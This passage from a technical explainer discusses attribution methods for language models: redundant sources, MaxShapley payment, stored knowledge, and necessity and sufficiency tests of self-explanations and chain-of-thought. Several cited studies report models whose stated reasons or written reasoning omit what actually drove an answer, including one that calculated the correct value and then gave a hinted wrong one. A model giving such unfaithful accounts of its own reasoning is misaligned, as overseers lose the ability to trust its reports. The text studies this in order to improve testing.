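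An analyst who has found the copies can treat them as one feature. In the example with five copies, ContextCite would then give the group a weight of 9.2 instead of 0.57 for each copy. The analyst can report this weight with a list of where the fact appears.

### Dividing payment between overlapping sources

Some attributions do need to divide credit among copies. When a search engine answers a question directly, fewer people visit the websites it used, and the publishers may want payment. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) propose a way to divide credit among the retrieved documents. They reject leave-one-out for this purpose partly because it gives too little credit to redundant sources.

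MaxShapley first asks a language model to break the answer into key points and give each a weight. The model then scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is the sum, over all the key points, of the point's weight times the highest support from any document in the set:

v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ · maxᵢ∈S vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is document i's support for point j, and wⱼ is the point's weight. Each document's credit is its Shapley value. Under this best-source rule, a second document adds value to a point only if it supports the point better than the first.

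Suppose an answer has one key point with a weight of 1, and two documents support it with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The better document contributes 0.9 if we add it first and 0.3 if we add it second, so its credit is the average, 0.6. The other contributes 0.6 if we add it first and 0 if we add it second, so its credit is 0.3. We can also get these numbers without going through the orders. Both documents cover the support from 0 to 0.6, so they share it equally and get 0.3 each. Only the better document covers the support from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gets another 0.3.

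This is the rule from the story of the three men whose pay depended on the best score, and it means exact Shapley values take little computation. Once the support scores are available, the method only has to sort them for each key point. Patel and colleagues report that its choice of relevant documents agreed well with human labels on three sets of questions. They also report that it processed less than 6% as much text as exact Shapley values required with a general measure of answer quality.

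The rule can still reward repetition. Suppose the publisher of the better document posts a second copy and the search engine retrieves both. The three documents share the first 0.6 equally, and the two copies share the remaining 0.3. Each copy gets 0.35 and the rival gets 0.2. The publisher's total rises from 0.6 to 0.7, although the second copy adds no information. Merging the copies before dividing the credit would prevent this.

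MaxShapley uses only the question, the documents and the finished answer, so its scores measure how well the documents support the answer, not what caused it. A document can earn credit even if it had no effect on the search engine's model or repeats what the model already knew. That may be reasonable for payment, but an engineer looking for the cause of an error needs to test the model that produced the answer.

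### What the model already knows

A language model may be able to answer from what it learned in training. Suppose a prompt includes an article that says Paris is the capital of France, and the model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.99 with the article and 0.95 without it. The article's leave-one-out score is ln 0.99 − ln 0.95, or about 0.04, compared with 4.6 for a single copy of the net income figure. Its ContextCite weight without the penalty would be about 1.7, compared with 9.2 for the figure.

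In the terms used for the phishing filter, the empty set of sources is sufficient, so it is the only minimal sufficient set and no source in the prompt counts as contributing. If we treat the model's stored knowledge as another feature, the article and that knowledge are two routes to the same answer, like the two features in "A or B". The analyst can remove the article by editing the prompt, but not the stored knowledge.

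Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a source can support a statement and still get a low score if the model answers from what it learned in training rather than from the context. But a low score can't show that the model ignored the source, because the score would be just as low if the model had used the source but could have produced the same answer without it.

To study this problem, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, added knowledge to three models by training them further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then compared attributions before and after. Each multiple-choice question came with six passages, three from the new training documents and three from documents left out of that training. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

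The rankings changed considerably after training. The researchers compared the rankings from before and after training using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest results were close to chance. Scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability also tended to fall after training, as we would expect if the model needed the passages less.

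Part of the change in rankings may have other causes. Further training can alter a model in ways unrelated to the facts it learns, and methods that use random samples can give different rankings even for the same model, as ContextCite did for Yuan and colleagues. Comparing models before and after training doesn't separate these effects, but a second run on the original model and a run on a model trained on unrelated documents would help.

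Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a passage the same importance whether or not the model has also learned the fact that the passage states. This standard is reasonable for finding passages that support an answer, but wrong for finding passages that the answer needed, because a model that has learned a fact depends less on a passage stating it. A leave-one-out score that falls after training may therefore be correct.

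The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the new training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages and the original model could not. On these questions, removing passages of either kind should have little effect, so near-chance results are unsurprising. The results still show that an analyst can't treat a low score as a sign that a particular passage was in the training data.

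The experiment also showed redundancy among the passages themselves. Before the additional training, the six passages improved the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Keeping only the three that TracLLM ranked highest preserved all of this improvement, but removing those three eliminated only 44% of it, so the other three could supply much of the same help.

An analyst can test for stored knowledge by asking the question without any documents. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 9% of the questions correctly without documents, and the other models answered almost none correctly. But this test can miss knowledge that a model recalls only when the prompt contains a relevant cue. Five of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers in the failed validity check survived because, according to the researchers, the model recalled the public source. It had not answered those five questions correctly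 without documents, so the unmasked pages may have helped it recognize the report.

Changing a fact can reveal more than deleting it. If the analyst replaces the net income with a different number everywhere in the report and the model gives the new number, the model follows the prompt over any stored knowledge that conflicts with it. If the analyst changes only one copy, the answer shows which page the model follows when the pages conflict. It doesn't show which page supplied the original answer, because all the copies agreed then.

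## Testing the reasons a model gives for its own output

An analyst can also ask a language model directly which parts of its input led to an answer. The reply, known as a *self-explanation*, is more text from the same model, so the analyst has to test it like any other attribution. Suppose a language model replaces the phishing filter, follows the same rule, and explains its flag by naming the malicious link. This explanation is correct if it means the link was enough for a flag, but wrong if it means the message would have passed without the link.

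### Advisors and risky prompts

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested both readings on two tasks. In the first, a model matched each of 100 synthetic clients, described by 18 fields such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of 100 synthetic prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. The model also had to choose the three features that most influenced its decision from a fixed list and rank them.

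The researchers then scored each feature in two ways. Its necessity was the share of three trials in which changing that feature alone changed the decision. Its sufficiency was the share of three trials in which the decision stayed the same when they kept that feature and removed the other changeable ones. They used a rank correlation to compare these scores with the model's stated order.

| Measure | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
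|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature had a higher necessity than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature had a higher sufficiency than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Correlation between necessity and sufficiency orders, range across models | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.38 to 0.87 |

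The stated reasons therefore carry some information, but they don't reliably identify the three strongest features. Four of the eight "models" in the averages are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, so it accounts for half of each average. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 less often left out a feature with a higher sufficiency. In advisor choice, the rate fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% with the most.

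The last row of the table matters because the instructions told models to give a single ranking that considered both what would change the outcome and what would determine it alone. No ranking can match two different orders perfectly. If the two orders have a correlation of r, a ranking's average correlation with them can't exceed √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.82 when r is 0.35. The models averaged about 0.35 in advisor choice, so the conflict between the two questions explains only part of the shortfall.

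Some of that conflict may come from the different removal methods. In advisor choice, the researchers measured necessity by replacing a field with a very different valid value, and sufficiency by marking the other 17 fields as unknown. For the risky prompts, they deleted text in both tests, and the two orders agreed better. Those prompts also had far fewer features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the removal method.

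The rates for unnamed features are also hard to interpret. In advisor choice, the weakest of three named features is compared with the strongest of 15 unnamed ones. With only three trials per feature, the highest of 15 scores will sometimes be high by chance.

For the risky prompts, a one-point change in the rating counted as a different decision. When the researchers replaced the top-named segment with another wording of the same risk, two models changed their ratings in 31% of trials on average. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that tests of self-explanations should account for models giving different outputs to the same input, instead of treating one run as definitive.

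Everyone who wrote the 2026 study works at BNY, a bank, and they can't release the exact records, so outsiders can't rerun the same test. Real clients and prompts may also give different results. The researchers state that the scores describe how decisions respond to changed inputs, not the computation inside the model.

### Scoring the phishing filter's reasons

The phishing message shows what these tests can miss when there are two routes. Every feature has a necessity of 0. The link (A) has a sufficiency of 1, and the demand (B), the password request (C) and the greeting (D) each have a sufficiency of 0. The table gives the scores for four possible answers from the model.

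| Stated top three | Correlation with sufficiency | Does an unnamed feature score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.87 | no |
| A, D, B | 0.87 | no |
| B, C, A | −0.87 | no |
| B, C, D | undefined | yes, the link |

The first answer names all the contributing features. The second replaces the password request with the greeting, which the filter ignores, and gets the same result. The third lists one complete route and then the other, and gets the worst possible correlation for these scores. Even a perfect order can't reach a correlation of 1, because the demand and the password request have the same score.

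The correlation with necessity is undefined for all four answers because all the necessity scores are equal. Pawar and colleagues exclude such responses from their averages, so their average necessity correlations leave out inputs on which no single change matters. These are the inputs where it is most important for an explanation to mention a second route.

### Testing the named features together

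In a joint test, the analyst applies the keep-only and removal tests to the full set of features that the model names. If the model names only the link, the flag survives both tests. Its survival after the link is removed shows that the explanation left out a route, and the deletion algorithm can then find {B, C} among the remaining features.

An explanation can pass both tests and still be incomplete. Suppose the model's explanation lists the link, the greeting and the demand. Keeping these three preserves the flag, and removing them leaves only the password request, which isn't enough to trigger it. The analyst has to test smaller sets to find that the greeting has no effect and that the demand has an effect only in combination with the password request.

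For the risky prompts, testing every subset of segments would take few extra runs. A prompt with three segments has eight subsets, and the single-feature tests already cover all but the ordinary request alone, since removing one segment is the same as keeping the other two. With four segments, the tests cover nine of the 16 subsets. The remaining seven are the six pairs and the ordinary request alone, so three trials of each would take 21 runs per prompt.

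Testing every subset of the 18 client fields would take more than 262,000 runs for each client, even with one trial per subset. Testing the three named fields together takes two runs, or six with three trials each. As with any removal method, the analyst should also run the model with every field marked unknown.

Pawar and colleagues compared sets of named and unnamed features in advisor choice, but they averaged the features' separate scores. The three named features had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. Averaging separate scores can't detect a route that needs several features. In the phishing message, B and C have an average sufficiency of 0, although together they are enough for a flag. The definitions in their 2024 study already apply to sets as well as single features, so joint tests would fit the same framework.

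Removing passages together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. *CUE-R* (2026) removed two supporting retrieved passages separately and together for 51 questions. In 13.7% of cases, removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did.

The reliability of joint tests depends on the quality of the edits. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used one language model to edit concepts out of questions to test another model's explanations. A manual check found that a few edits removed a concept from some parts of a question but not others. The remaining mention has the same effect as an unmasked copy of a fact in a document.

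### Words and hints that agree with the existing answer

Another kind of test adds a possible reason to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models this way by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into questions. In one question, a 72-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a passage implied that an older man was outdoors. Describing a building in the passage as "greyish" raised the model's probability for "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%. The model's explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground, so it counted as unfaithful.

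Larger models mentioned influential words more reliably in their explanations. But Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that inserting one word can't measure "redundant justifications", because adding a second sufficient reason barely changes the output.

The test can therefore penalize a good explanation. Suppose a model flags a message that contains a demand and a password request, and we add a malicious link. The message is still flagged, so an explanation that mentions the link appears to cite something irrelevant.

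One measure is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the prediction and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 10 of 100 insertions change the prediction, and the model mentions all 10, plus 10 others that were sufficient but redundant. The correlation is then 0.67 instead of 1. F-AUROC, a proposed alternative, would be 0.94 for the same explanations. It is less affected because it doesn't depend on how rare the influential insertions are.

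Tests with hints are usually designed to avoid redundancy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tells a model that a Stanford professor favours an answer the model did not give without the hint, and examines the model's written reasoning only if it switches to that answer. In those cases the hint was necessary for the switch, so the reasoning should arguably mention it. The results don't show what a model would report when a hint supports the answer it would have given anyway.

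*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of two models on 50 arithmetic problems each, 36 of them with a correct hint. On those 36, following the hint and doing the calculation gave the same answer, so only wrong hints could show which one a model had relied on. Another model, deepseek-v4-pro, followed all 12 wrong hints with one wording and none of four with another. In one case, it calculated the correct value and then gave the hinted one as its answer. These samples are too small to estimate how often this happens, but the case shows that correct written working doesn't guarantee that the answer came from it.

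When a hint and a calculation agree, an analyst can test them as two routes:

1. Remove the hint. If the answer stays the same, the calculation is enough.
2. Restore the hint and remove a number that the calculation needs. If the answer stays the same, the hint is enough.
3. Remove both. If the answer changes, it depended on having at least one of them.

If all three results hold, an explanation that mentions only the calculation is incomplete, but it correctly names a route that was enough to produce the answer. As with the copies of a fact in a document, replacing the hint with a wrong one shows which route the model follows when the two conflict, but not which one produced the original answer.

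### Reasoning steps that can replace one another

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers test whether the answer depends on it by deleting individual steps. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by removing each sentence in turn and by keeping each sentence alone. They multiply the share of steps that are necessary by one minus the share that are sufficient alone, and treat a score near zero as a sign that the reasoning is "decorative". When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, 0.1% of its steps were necessary and 98.2% were sufficient alone.

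The phishing filter would also score zero if its four features were reasoning steps, since none is necessary. Basu and Chakraborty recognize that redundant reasoning can look decorative, but they argue that redundancy can't explain such low figures. They reason that with k independent routes, removing a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes.

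This argument fails because the inequality limits k to *at most* 1,000, and because two routes are enough to explain a necessity of zero, as in the phishing message.

Other experiments suggest that redundancy is common in written reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that, for four models solving mathematics problems, more than 90% of steps could be deleted one at a time without changing the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports weak results from changing single steps and attributes them to the model's ability to recover the answer from the other steps.

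A better test is to remove all the reasoning, and Basu and Chakraborty do something close to this by asking for the answer directly. On mathematics, Kimi-K2.5 was 96% accurate with reasoning and 2% accurate without it, so the reasoning as a whole clearly mattered, even though only 1.4% of its steps were individually necessary. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged film reviews about as accurately without reasoning as with it, so the review itself was usually enough for that task. Few steps were individually necessary in either case, but only in the mathematics case was this because the steps were redundant with one another.

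The researchers also varied the evidence in synthetic tasks. For two of the three models whose reasoning they had classed as decorative, steps were most often necessary when cues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story but criticizes the acting. For the third, steps were most often necessary in multi-step arithmetic. Conflict may make a step necessary because the remaining cues no longer support the same answer.

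### Asking for an edit or a prediction

A list of the top three reasons can't express the phishing rule, so part of the remedy is to ask the model a different question. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit an input so that their own prediction changes, then runs them on the edited version. For the phishing message, deleting only the link would fail, while deleting both the link and the demand would succeed. The model therefore has to propose a set of features, which the edit tests jointly. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked.

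An edit can also succeed by deleting too much, so the study measures how close each edited version stays to the original. Even a minimal edit may omit a contributing feature, as {A, B} omits the password request. The analyst can ask the model for several edits, or for every combination of features that would have been enough to produce the output, and test each one.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps others predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. About 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% from two small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer. The result of such a test depends on which altered inputs are used. Someone told that the filter flags messages because of links would correctly predict its output for 14 of the 16 combinations of features. They would be wrong only on the two combinations with a demand and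 a password request but no link, which a random sample could easily miss.

Researchers can test an explanation more directly by training a model to follow a known rule. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of a choice, then asked them to report the weights. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that guided their decisions. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so general knowledge about such choices doesn't explain the result. Reports of weights can't show whether a model would report a second route, but researchers could use the same method to train a model on the phishing rule and ask it what would have been enough for a flag.
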